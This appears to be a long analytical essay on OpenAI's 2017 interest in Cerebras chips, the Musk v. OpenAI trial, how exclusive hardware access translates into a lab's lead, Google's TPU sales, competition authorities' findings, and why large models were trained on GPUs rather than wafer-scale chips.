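Musk's lawyers presented the Cerebras shares as part of a pattern. Local News Matters reported that Steven Molo, their lead lawyer, went through several of OpenAI's transactions with companies in which Brockman had an interest and accused him of a conflict. Molo also read out an August 2017 entry from Brockman's journal, written during the negotiations, in which Brockman wondered what would take him to a billion dollars. When Altman testified, the lawyers raised OpenAI's dealings with Cerebras and two other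 companies in which he held stakes. They also pointed to a share of Altman's family office, then worth $10 million, that Altman had given Brockman in 2017, and argued that it could have made Brockman side with him.

Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's lawyers evidently thought some of the evidence about Cerebras would help them. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that the lawyers tried to introduce evidence about Brockman's investment and that Musk's team apparently objected.

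The two sides also disagreed about why the 2017 negotiations had failed. Musk testified that his co-founders had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible. He also said that his majority was supposed to shrink quickly as new investors joined. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman recalled Musk suggesting he might pass control to his children, which made Altman uncomfortable. The emails of September 2017 support Altman's account on one point, because Sutskever and Brockman named control as their main worry. But in the same email they admitted that they had let the prospect of financial gain influence their decisions.

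Someone who urges his employer to buy a company he owns shares in has a conflict of interest even if the purchase makes sense, and the usual remedy is to disclose the shares to everyone who has to approve it. Musk knew about the proposed merger, but Brockman says he did not tell Musk about his Cerebras shares. How strong a motive they could have given him depends partly on how much they were worth. Glitchwire, an unsigned website, reports that he held about 78,000 shares at the end of 2025, worth $14.4 million at the price of Cerebras's public offering. If this is right, they were worth about 0.05 percent as much as his stake in OpenAI, which was valued at almost $30 billion. But Brockman had no stake in OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, so the Cerebras shares may have mattered much more to him then.

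Glitchwire also quotes a 2017 email in which Brockman supposedly wrote that exclusive access to Cerebras hardware would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google. The wording closely resembles the July 12 memo that Sutskever sent, so the site may have misquoted that memo and named the wrong author.

On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit company and sued after the legal deadline. The jury could accept that argument without deciding whether the Cerebras shares had created a conflict of interest.

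### How the forecasts turned out

In the July memo, Sutskever used several forecasts to argue for large investments in hardware. He saw good reason to expect deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. That would have meant a 10,000-fold increase by mid-2021 and a 100,000-fold increase by mid-2022. He thought the gains would come from new, highly parallel designs rather than smaller transistors.

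Actual chips improved far more slowly. A typical GPU in mid-2017 peaked at about 10 teraflops in 32-bit arithmetic, which was then usual. The A100, Nvidia's leading GPU in mid-2021, reached 312 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, about 30 times as much as the 2017 GPU. The H100, introduced in 2022, reached about 1,000 teraflops, or 100 times as much as the 2017 GPU. Even with the switch to less precise numbers, peak speed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

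Cerebras built the kind of parallel hardware Sutskever had in mind, but it also fell short of the forecast. The CS-2 of 2021 had a dense peak of 7.5 petaflops, 750 times that of a 2017 GPU. The Next Platform estimated its price at $2.5 million, about 900 times the $2,700 per GPU in OpenAI's 2017 budget. By this rough measure, the CS-2 provided no more arithmetic per dollar than OpenAI had expected from ordinary GPUs four years earlier.

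The forecast of faster hardware also explains why Sutskever thought AGI might be close. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to have a real chance of producing it. If the 5,000 GPUs he asked for had become 10,000 times faster, they could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in twelve hours at their peak rate, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for all of GPT-4's training. So he thought OpenAI might be able to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 every night as early as 2021, two years before it released GPT-4.

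Sutskever allowed another two to four years to find the right algorithm, which would have put AGI between 2023 and 2025. Musk, one of the more optimistic forecasters, told the jury in spring 2026 that he expected AGI "as soon as next year". Sutskever also predicted that by mid-2020 robotics would be completely solved, chatbots would be convincing, and AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions. Robotics remains unsolved, ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and AI reached the other two goals years late.

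His estimate of the cost also looks low now. He believed that it would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware to build AGI. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion, five times that amount, on computing in 2026 alone, and it is still working towards AGI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memo's figure covered only the hardware for building AGI, while the $50 billion also pays for running ChatGPT, which had more than 900 million weekly users in January.

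Sutskever was right that OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially. His plan for 2017 came to at most $18 million, including running costs. To reach $50 billion in nine years, spending has to multiply by about 2.4 each year. OpenAI got much of the computing power he expected from faster chips by buying many more chips.

The Cerebras chip also took longer than OpenAI had reason to expect. Zilis wrote to Musk in March 2018 that OpenAI should have one to test that August. Cerebras did not have a working system until July 2019, after spending nearly $200 million, about six times OpenAI's 2017 revenue. If the companies had merged, OpenAI would probably have paid much of that bill and had no wafer-scale machine to train on for about two years.

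## When does exclusive access to better chips give a lab a lead?

A better chip puts a lab ahead only if four conditions hold. The chip has to be much better for the whole job of training a model, the manufacturer has to deliver it in large numbers, and the lab's software has to run on it without a long delay. Rivals also have to go without it, or anything nearly as good, for long enough to matter. The 2017 plan for Cerebras depended on all four. Even when they hold, the lead is fairly short. At current growth rates, a chip that provides ten times as much computing for the money puts a lab about 17 months ahead.

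### How far ahead a better chip puts a lab

Suppose a lab and its rivals spend the same amount on training, and the lab's exclusive chip provides k times as much computing per dollar. The lab can then put k times as much arithmetic into a model. If the arithmetic in the rivals' largest models grows g-fold each year, they reach the lab's level after L years, where g^L = k. Solving for L gives

L = ln k / ln g.

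If training compute grows fourfold a year, a chip ten times better gives a lab a lead of about 1.7 years, and one three times better about 0.8 years. Growth is now somewhat faster, at fivefold a year since 2020 for the largest language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The cost of training them rises 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49-fold, which together imply 5.2-fold growth, close to the observed rate. With fivefold growth, the lead falls to 1.4 years for the tenfold chip and about eight months for the threefold chip. The lead grows with the logarithm of the chip's improvement, so even a chip 100 times better would give a lead of only 2.9 years.

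L measures how far ahead the lab is, not how long it stays ahead. If the exclusive chip improves as fast as other chips and all budgets grow equally, the lab can stay L years ahead while the exclusivity lasts. If the chip never improves, ordinary chips, which improve 1.49-fold a year, catch up in 5.8 years for a tenfold advantage and 2.8 years for a threefold one. If the exclusivity ends, the advantage lasts only until rivals have bought and installed the same chip.

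A hardware lead would last longer if the computing power used for training grew more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and expects runs to reach nine months, roughly the longest worth doing, by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a tenfold chip advantage would give a lead of 1.8 years. Chip supply may also limit growth. Epoch AI points out that the leading labs don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so for now their share can grow. Later, their computing power may have to grow at about the same rate as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter currently rises 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold advantage would last 2.5 years.

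The model covers only computing power. A lab with better training methods can build a better AI model with less computation, so exclusive access to better chips may not put a lab ahead in AI models.

### What shortens the lead

A chip that arrives late loses part of its advantage because ordinary chips keep improving. If they improve 1.49-fold a year, a chip planned to be ten times better is only 6.7 times better when it arrives a year late, and the lab's lead shrinks by three months. This assumes the lab keeps training on ordinary chips while it waits. If it instead holds back its next model until the new chips arrive, it loses the whole year.

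An exclusive chip gives a lab a smaller lead if supply is limited. If the chip provides k times as much computing per dollar as other chips, and the lab can spend only a share s of its budget on it, the lab's total computing rises by a factor of 1 + s(k − 1). For a chip with ten times the computing per dollar and a tenth of the budget, that factor is 1.9, which gives a lead of less than five months.

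Rivals can also outspend the lab. If they spend r times as much, the effective advantage is k/r, so a rival with ten times the budget cancels out a tenfold chip advantage. In 2017, even if OpenAI had spent the money for its planned 5,000 GPUs on a chip ten times better, it would have had only half the computing power of Google Brain's estimated 100,000 GPUs.

| Situation | Effective advantage | Lead with fourfold growth | Lead with fivefold growth |
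|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold chip, equal budgets | 10 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Tenfold chip, one year late | 6.7 | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
| Tenfold chip, rival spends three times as much | 3.3 | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| Threefold chip, equal budgets | 3 | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| Tenfold chip for a tenth of the budget | 1.9 | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

Budgets also grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic is increasing its spending on computing fourfold a year, and OpenAI threefold. If the two had equal budgets today and these rates continued, Anthropic would overcome a threefold chip advantage held by OpenAI in just under four years, without better hardware of its own.

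### From a better chip to a bigger model

In the formula, k is the advantage in the total cost of computing, and chips are only part of that cost. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's parent company put about 60 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure that quarter into servers and 40 percent into data centres and networking equipment. Suppose a new chip made servers ten times cheaper for the same computing power and changed nothing else. The total cost would fall to 46 percent of its previous level, so k would be 2.2 and the lead would be under six months. A chip that also needed less power, space or networking equipment would raise k further, which was part of the appeal of wafer-scale processors.

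The CS-3 does not pass this test for ordinary dense models. At the dense rates estimated earlier, it provides about a quarter as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100. Under the formula, a lab using the CS-3 would be ten months behind rivals with the same budget.

Cerebras machines would also be too few to make much difference to a leading lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s for research, training and inference. The capacity that Cerebras reported in May 2026 was equivalent to about 800 CS-3s. At their estimated dense rate, these machines match roughly 12,500 H100s, or 0.7 percent of OpenAI's total. A lab that wanted to train its largest models on an exclusive chip would have to help pay for a large expansion of production and find somewhere to put the machines.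 Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which is longer than the lead a lab would get from a chip ten times better.

The time spent moving software can also use up the lead. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, after the two companies became partners in July 2019. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that the move was still going on 17 months later. OpenAI released GPT-3 during that time, so the move did not set it back 17 months. But a lab that could not train new models during a move that long would lose the entire lead from a tenfold chip.

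Changing chips is often harder than changing clouds, because code that controls a chip directly usually works on only one type. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, runs only on Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, runs only on Amazon's. Large labs can learn to manage several types. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it can switch fairly quickly to a better chip from any of the three companies. The more rivals can use several types of chip, the less a lab with an exclusive chip can count on them being delayed by having to rewrite their software.

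### Google's TPU

Google's TPU is the longest real test of exclusive access. The first version, which Alphabet dates to 2015, could run trained models but not train them. The second, presented in 2017, could do both. Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in February 2018, so it had exclusive use of them for about three years. For the next eight years, outsiders could use TPUs only in Google's own data centres.

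Google trained its largest language models on TPUs. In April 2022 it presented PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens using 6,144 TPUs. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, this took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-3 two years earlier. Google also trained the first Gemini models, released in December 2023, on TPUs.

OpenAI still took the lead. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google spent much of 2023 catching up. Google did not lack computing power, since it had trained the larger model, PaLM, first. But OpenAI, unlike Google, had turned its model into a chatbot that anyone could use, a step that did not depend on having better chips.

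OpenAI also had a good substitute for TPUs in Nvidia's GPUs. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, ranking it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed. Nvidia kept improving the GPUs in such machines, and OpenAI eventually trained GPT-4 with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times as much as Google had used for PaLM.

A company's total stock of chips is a poor guide to how many it will give to one training run. Google divided its chips among many teams and products. In a July 2017 memo that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that he had heard that Google Brain's experiments used up the quotas of DeepMind, Google's other AI lab, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Google merged the two labs into Google DeepMind in April 2023.

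At the end of 2025, ten years after the first TPU, Google DeepMind still had no clear lead in computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it had the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, slightly fewer than OpenAI, though the ranges overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, Meta's lab about 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about 615,000. OpenAI owned very little of the hardware it used, and had quadrupled its computing power in each of the two previous years by renting more.

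TPUs made computing cheaper for Google. Epoch AI calculates that in late 2025 the TPU v6e provided about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 and 3.3 times as much as its GB200. At fivefold growth a year, these ratios are equivalent to leads of seven and nine months. The calculation favours Google because it uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for a TPU but what customers pay Nvidia for a GPU, which includes Nvidia's large profit. Much of the advantage therefore comes from not paying a chip company's margin, and other companies can avoid that margin too by designing their own chips. By the same measure, Amazon's Trainium2 provides three-quarters as much performance per dollar as the TPU v6e.

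### Google sells to its competitors

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. In April 2026 it announced a second agreement for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs from 2027, to power its most advanced models and serve its customers (Anthropic, 2026). Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce the chips, gave a more exact figure of 3.5 gigawatts in a securities filing (Tom's Hardware, *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*). Claude competes directly with Gemini, so Google was supplying a rival on a very large scale.

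In February 2026 The Decoder reported that Meta had also signed a contract worth several billion dollars to rent Google's TPUs for developing new models. SiliconANGLE (2026) added that Meta was in separate talks to buy millions of TPUs for its own data centres but had not reached an agreement.

Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026). IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google now earns money from TPUs through cloud rental, direct sales and a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103 percent from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*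 (2026) lists TPU systems among the causes.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in April that some leading AI labs wanted TPUs in their own data centres. He gave the return on investment as one reason to sell to them. Larger volumes also lower Google's costs, and the income helps to pay for the next generation of chips. Keeping a chip exclusive can make it less competitive, because the company has to cover the whole cost of each new design from its own use, while a competitor such as Nvidia can spread its design costs over the entire market.

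Google still meets its own needs first. Pichai said in April that Google plans first for the computing power Google DeepMind needs to develop its models, and in July he again put this ahead of cloud customers. Google was short of computing power at the time, and he said its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. When chips are scarce, a supplier can favour its own lab by supplying it first, without refusing anyone else.

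Google also keeps a cost advantage over the labs that buy its chips. In August 2026, a Morgan Stanley analyst assumed a gross margin of 30 percent on TPU sales, which means a buyer would pay 1.43 times what the chip costs Google. With fivefold annual growth, that difference is equivalent to a lead of less than three months. By selling TPUs, Google gives up most of its hardware lead over its customers in exchange for the profit on the chips.

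### When refusing rivals pays

In economics, input foreclosure means that a company cuts its competitors off from something they need or makes it more expensive for them. This can harm competitors only if they have no good alternative, and it is worth doing only if the company gains more from weakening them than it loses in sales.

The second condition can be written as a comparison. Let P be the profit the supplier gives up by refusing to sell. Let R be the revenue its rival loses as a result, d the share of that revenue that moves to the supplier's own AI business, and m the profit margin there. Refusing pays if

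d × R × m > P.

Morgan Stanley estimated that every 500,000 TPUs Google sells to outside data centres could add $13 billion to its revenue, or $26,000 per chip (Fortune, 2025). At a 30 percent margin, refusing to sell that many to a rival would cost Google $3.9 billion in gross profit. Google Cloud's operating margin was about 33 percent in early 2026. At that margin, if half of the rival's lost business went to Google, the rival would have to lose about $24 billion in revenue over the life of the chips before Google made up for that loss. For comparison, Anthropic's total annualised revenue was just over $30 billion in April 2026.

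Anthropic would lose that much only if it could not replace the chips. It already uses two other kinds, and GPUs account for roughly 80 percent of revenue from AI accelerators, according to Patel and Singh. If Google refused to supply its chips, Anthropic's costs would probably rise and the $13 billion would probably go to Nvidia or Amazon. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would bear some of the damage.

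If TPUs had no close substitute, or if Google expected the first lab to build AGI to capture most of the market, R would be enormous, and refusing to sell could pay off even if Google gave up a lot of revenue. OpenAI's founders saw the Cerebras chip in much the same way in 2017.

An independent chip company has no AI business of its own to protect, so it gains nothing directly from refusing customers. A lab that wants exclusive access has to pay it at least as much as it could earn by selling to everyone. Exclusivity is therefore expensive when the company already has a successful chip, and cheaper when it is a start-up with no product, because nobody knows what its other sales would be worth. The best time to buy exclusivity is before the chip exists, but that is also when the buyer knows least about whether it will work. If the lab buys the whole company, as OpenAI considered doing with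 Cerebras, it still gives up the revenue from the customers it turns away.

### What competition authorities have found

The FTC's staff report of January 2025 is the most detailed official study of these arrangements. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. In return, the labs had committed to spend billions of dollars on their partners' cloud services. The FTC ordered all five companies to provide internal documents, which its staff quote without naming the company that supplied them.

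The staff's main concern about computing power was foreclosure, meaning that a cloud company that owns part of a lab might limit the computing power it supplies to other labs. The staff did not report that any company had done so on purpose, but they found signs that the partnerships had used up scarce capacity. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. Late that year, developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds.

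The report also describes the opposite problem, in which a partnership restricts the customer. Exclusive contracts and spending commitments can stop a lab from using other clouds, which makes it harder for those clouds to grow. A cloud's own chips can also make it harder for a lab to leave. When the FTC's staff wrote the report, Amazon and Google offered their AI chips only through their clouds, so a lab using those chips had to change chips if it left. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major lab did not train only on a competitor's chips. Google has since decided to sell TPU systems, so its chips are now less closely tied to its cloud.

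The FTC staff did not decide whether any of the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law. They wrote that the answer would depend on what substitutes were available, how important the product was, and the state of competition among cloud providers and among labs. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later.

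In July 2024 the European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Department of Justice and the FTC also warned in a joint statement that a few companies might come to control inputs such as specialised chips. The CMA examined the same three partnerships and concluded that none of them qualified for a full investigation under its merger rules. It decided in March 2025, for example, that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Merger rules are poorly suited to supply contracts, because a contract can give a lab most of a supplier's output without any control over the supplier.

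### Labs' own chips

A lab can also get exclusive hardware by designing it. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and in October 2025 the two companies announced plans to install 10 gigawatts of systems that use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems* describes this project and OpenAI's orders from AMD and Cerebras as part of a search for cheaper alternatives to Nvidia. The Information has reported that Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip.

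Labs are now large enough for designing their own chips to make financial sense. OpenAI planned to spend roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026. If its own chip replaced a tenth of that computing at half the cost, it would save $2.5 billion a year. Designing a modern chip costs more than the nearly $200 million Cerebras spent on its first system, and Broadcom also takes a profit, but the savings could still be much larger than these costs.

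The savings from custom chips may not give OpenAI, Anthropic or Google a lead over the other two. If all three stop paying Nvidia's margin, each gets more computing for its money and their relative positions hardly change. Labs that can't afford to design a chip would fall behind. The custom chips also depend on a few shared suppliers. Broadcom works for both Google and OpenAI, and only a handful of factories can make advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory. A lab that controls its chip's design can still lose out to a rival that has reserved more factory capacity.

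Labs also influence chips they don't own. Anthropic works with Amazon's engineers on future versions of Trainium, and OpenAI helped Microsoft refine a chip called Maia. One company told the FTC's staff that such joint design had improved its cloud partner's performance per dollar. The cloud company can then offer the improved chip to other customers, including the lab's rivals, so the lab gets hardware suited to its models but not exclusive access.

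### Does a hardware lead make AI safer?

One argument for a lead is that it gives a lab time to be careful. A lab that is 17 months ahead could spend six months testing a model or fixing its faults and still release it first, whereas a lab level with its competitors would fall behind if it waited. By this argument, if one lab is more careful than the rest, everyone is better off when it has the best hardware. Sutskever made a related argument in the 2017 memo, writing that with enough funding OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

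*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill. If one team has a large advantage, the others can't catch up just by taking fewer precautions, and the leader has less need to do so. Exclusive access to a much better chip could give a lab that kind of advantage.

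The opposing argument is that a lead makes the other labs race harder. If rivals respond to an exclusive chip by increasing their training compute sevenfold a year instead of fivefold, the lead from a tenfold chip advantage falls from 17 months to 14. They may also save time by testing less. The leading lab can see them gaining and may decide waiting is too risky. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and gigawatt-scale chip purchases are hard to hide.

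OpenAI's emails support this concern. In February 2016 Musk told Sutskever that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors" and pressed him to bring a high sense of urgency to the company. The 2017 memo's list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI began with having the best AI results each year, and the published text contains no plan to slow down once OpenAI had the exclusive chip. To use its lead as time for caution, a lab would have to decide in advance how much of the lead to give up, and keep to that decision while its rivals caught up.

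A lab can also use more computing power directly for safety work. Anthropic said in 2025 that its additional TPUs would support more thorough testing and research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It said in the same announcement that the chips would keep its models at the cutting edge. Both uses need the same chips, so the effect on safety depends on how the lab divides them. Anthropic did not need exclusive access for this, since it was renting the chips from a competitor.

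A lead also gives others a reason to steal the model. When Musk forwarded the article about China's AI plans in July 2017, he warned his colleagues, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Rivals who can't train an equally large model without the exclusive chip could still copy a finished one. Most models can be adapted to run on other hardware, so a lab can lose its lead if its model's weights are stolen, even if no rival has the chip.

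## Why were the largest models trained on GPUs?

Cerebras's founders believed that communication limits AI. In the letter that opens its final prospectus, Cerebras says that communication is thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips, so the best computer keeps as much data as possible on one chip. But a GPU cluster can train a model well with links far slower than a wafer's wiring, as long as the data arrives before the GPUs run out of other work. By the end of 2024, the best clusters came close to meeting that condition, and each new generation of GPUs also added computing power and memory.

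Labs trained the first very large models before wafers were a realistic alternative to GPUs. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, a large model could not fit in the 18 GB of memory on Cerebras's CS-1, and Cerebras did not announce weight streaming until a year later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the first complete training runs on Cerebras clusters followed in 2023.

### Hiding the traffic behind the arithmetic

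Mixture-of-experts models put the most strain on the links between GPUs, because in nearly every layer each token must be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts and the results sent back. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts per layer, which its developers spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report by Nvidia, finds that on H100s this traffic takes 40 to 60 percent of training time before optimisation.

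DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market whose NVLink connections carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the software moves data between GPUs while they compute. Each GPU works on two micro-batches at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, and computes with one while the other's tokens travel to their experts. In the backward pass, the GPU computes the gradient of each layer's inputs first, because the preceding layer's gradients depend on it. The weight gradients aren't needed until the end of the update, so the GPU can compute them when it would otherwise be idle. According to DeepSeek, this schedule can overlap all of the communication with computation.

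DeepSeek also adapted the model to the network. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that each token may use experts in at most four of the eight servers. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and NVLink then copies it to the other GPUs there.

Hiding the traffic uses some of the GPU's own cores to handle the messages. DeepSeek set aside up to 20 of the H800's 132 cores for this during training. In Nvidia's tests, a similar schedule reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for expert traffic from 30–40 percent of each update to under 5 percent, but reserving the cores made matrix multiplication about 20 percent less efficient. Based on these figures, perfect links could have made the run at most about a third faster. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than what OpenAI's founders hoped in 2017 to get from a wafer.

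### From eight connected GPUs to 72

For years, only the eight GPUs in a server had fast direct links. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, announced in 2024, extends them to the 72 B200 GPUs in a rack. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, twice as much as an H100. All 64 GPUs that share DeepSeek-V3's experts would fit in one rack, so no token would have to cross the slower network to reach its expert.

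Nvidia timed the step that sends tokens to their experts. With 64 GPUs, it took 4,626 microseconds on H100s and 675 on GB200s. With eight GPUs, which fit in a single H100 server, it took 661 and 391 microseconds. Most of the H100s' delay with 64 GPUs therefore came from sending data between servers.

The rack's 72 GPUs have about 115,000 mm² of processor silicon, two and a half times the area of a WSE-3. But the wafer's internal network carries 214 petabits per second, about 200 times as much as all the NVLink connections in the rack. The wafer also avoids the rack's wiring. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Fricker, Cerebras's chief system architect, called the 5,000 cables in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack "a mess".

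Training speed depends much less on the links than these figures suggest. In Nvidia's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 ran 2.8 times as fast on GB200s as on H100s, at 1,048 teraflops per GPU versus 368. The GPU's peak rate had risen 2.5-fold, so the better links and larger memory together added only about 14 percent. The H100 software already moved most of the data between GPUs while they were computing. On the GB200, the main limit was that the CPU couldn't send instructions to the GPU fast enough, which a faster network would not have fixed.

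### Smaller numbers

GPUs also became faster by calculating with less precise numbers. Halving the bits in each number halves the memory and network traffic it needs, and lets a GPU multiply roughly twice as many numbers per second. DeepSeek-V3 was the first large open model to use 8-bit numbers for much of its training. Its developers first tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and found a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25 percent compared with 16-bit training.

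Nvidia then reduced training precision to 4 bits. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the numbers in each small block share a scaling factor that adjusts their range. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that came close to the accuracy of 8-bit training after 10 trillion tokens. In 2026 Nvidia used the method for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. Training it on 20 trillion tokens took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, seven times as much as Jais 2 70B, the largest published model trained on a Cerebras cluster.

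*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains how Nvidia kept the errors small. The software rounds each gradient up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct, so that tiny gradients don't all round to zero. It also keeps the most sensitive parts at higher precision, including the attention calculations and the last 16 layers. To measure the effect of the remaining errors, the researchers copied the model at three points in its training, switched the copies to 16 bits and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's error was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the copies. Nvidia sells the hardware for this format, so it has an interest in the result, but it also published the model and the recipe.

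The WSE-3 seems to run no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Kundu and colleagues list the same peak speed for the CS-3 at both precisions, whereas the GPUs' peak doubles at 8 bits.

### More memory beside the GPU

Nvidia's leading GPU had 16 GB of high-bandwidth memory in 2017. The H100 has 80 GB, the GB200 has 192 GB per GPU and the Vera Rubin generation has 288 GB. A 70-billion-parameter model that would fill fourteen H100s during training fits on six B200s, less than one server. A single Vera Rubin rack can hold the weights, gradients and optimiser data for a model with more than a trillion parameters.

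Programmers still have to divide such a model among the GPUs in the rack, which Cerebras's customers don't have to do. But larger memories reduce the time lost to this division. On GB200s, Nvidia split DeepSeek-V3 into four groups of layers instead of the eight it needed on H100s, so the GPUs spend less time waiting for the pipeline to fill. They also recompute fewer activations.

### How much of their peak do GPUs reach?

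Even well-run clusters use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. Google's researchers estimated that OpenAI reached about 21 percent of the GPUs' peak when it trained GPT-3. Meta reached about twice that percentage in its two large Llama runs.

Recent utilisation figures are lower still. Reflection AI trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average utilisation of 18 percent on B300 GPUs. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 21 percent for a much smaller run on A100s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), which has the broadest sample, found a mean of 25.1 percent over 608 production jobs.

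| Training run | GPUs | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | A100 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| 608 production jobs (2026) | 8 to 5,888 H100s per job | 25% on average |
| Beam (2026) | B300 | 18% on average, 21% in steady operation |

Part of the decline comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use smaller matrices. Nvidia found that matrix multiplication took less than half of the running time for DeepSeek-V3, compared with about 70 percent for the dense Llama 3 405B. The percentages also depend on which peak speed the developers divide by. Nvidia's 1,048 teraflops for DeepSeek-V3 are 42 percent of the GB200's 16-bit peak but only 21 percent of its 8-bit peak.

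A GPU that reaches only a small share of its peak speed can still be fast if the peak is high. If Beam's 18 percent refers to the 16-bit peak of about 2,500 teraflops, each GPU averaged 450 teraflops, more than three times as much as the A100s that trained Llama 2.

A wafer would need much higher utilisation than GPUs to match their performance for the same money. At the prices Kundu and colleagues give, one CS-3 costs as much as 57 H100s, which together sustain about 14 petaflops at 25 percent utilisation. To match that, the CS-3 would have to reach about 90 percent of its estimated dense peak of 15.6 petaflops. The only independent measurements, on a CS-2, imply a utilisation of about 25 percent.

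### Arithmetic per square millimetre

The WSE-3 has 29 times the area of the processor silicon in a B200 package, which Cerebras puts at about 1,600 mm². *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a dense 16-bit peak of 2.5 petaflops per GPU from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 rack. A wafer's worth of B200 silicon would therefore reach

29 × 2.5 = 72.5 petaflops.

If the WSE-3's dense rate is one eighth of its published 125 petaflops, or 15.6 petaflops, the B200 does 4.6 times as much arithmetic per unit of area. The WSE-3T runs the same silicon twice as fast, which reduces the B200's advantage to 2.3 times. The B200's advantage doubles at 8-bit precision.

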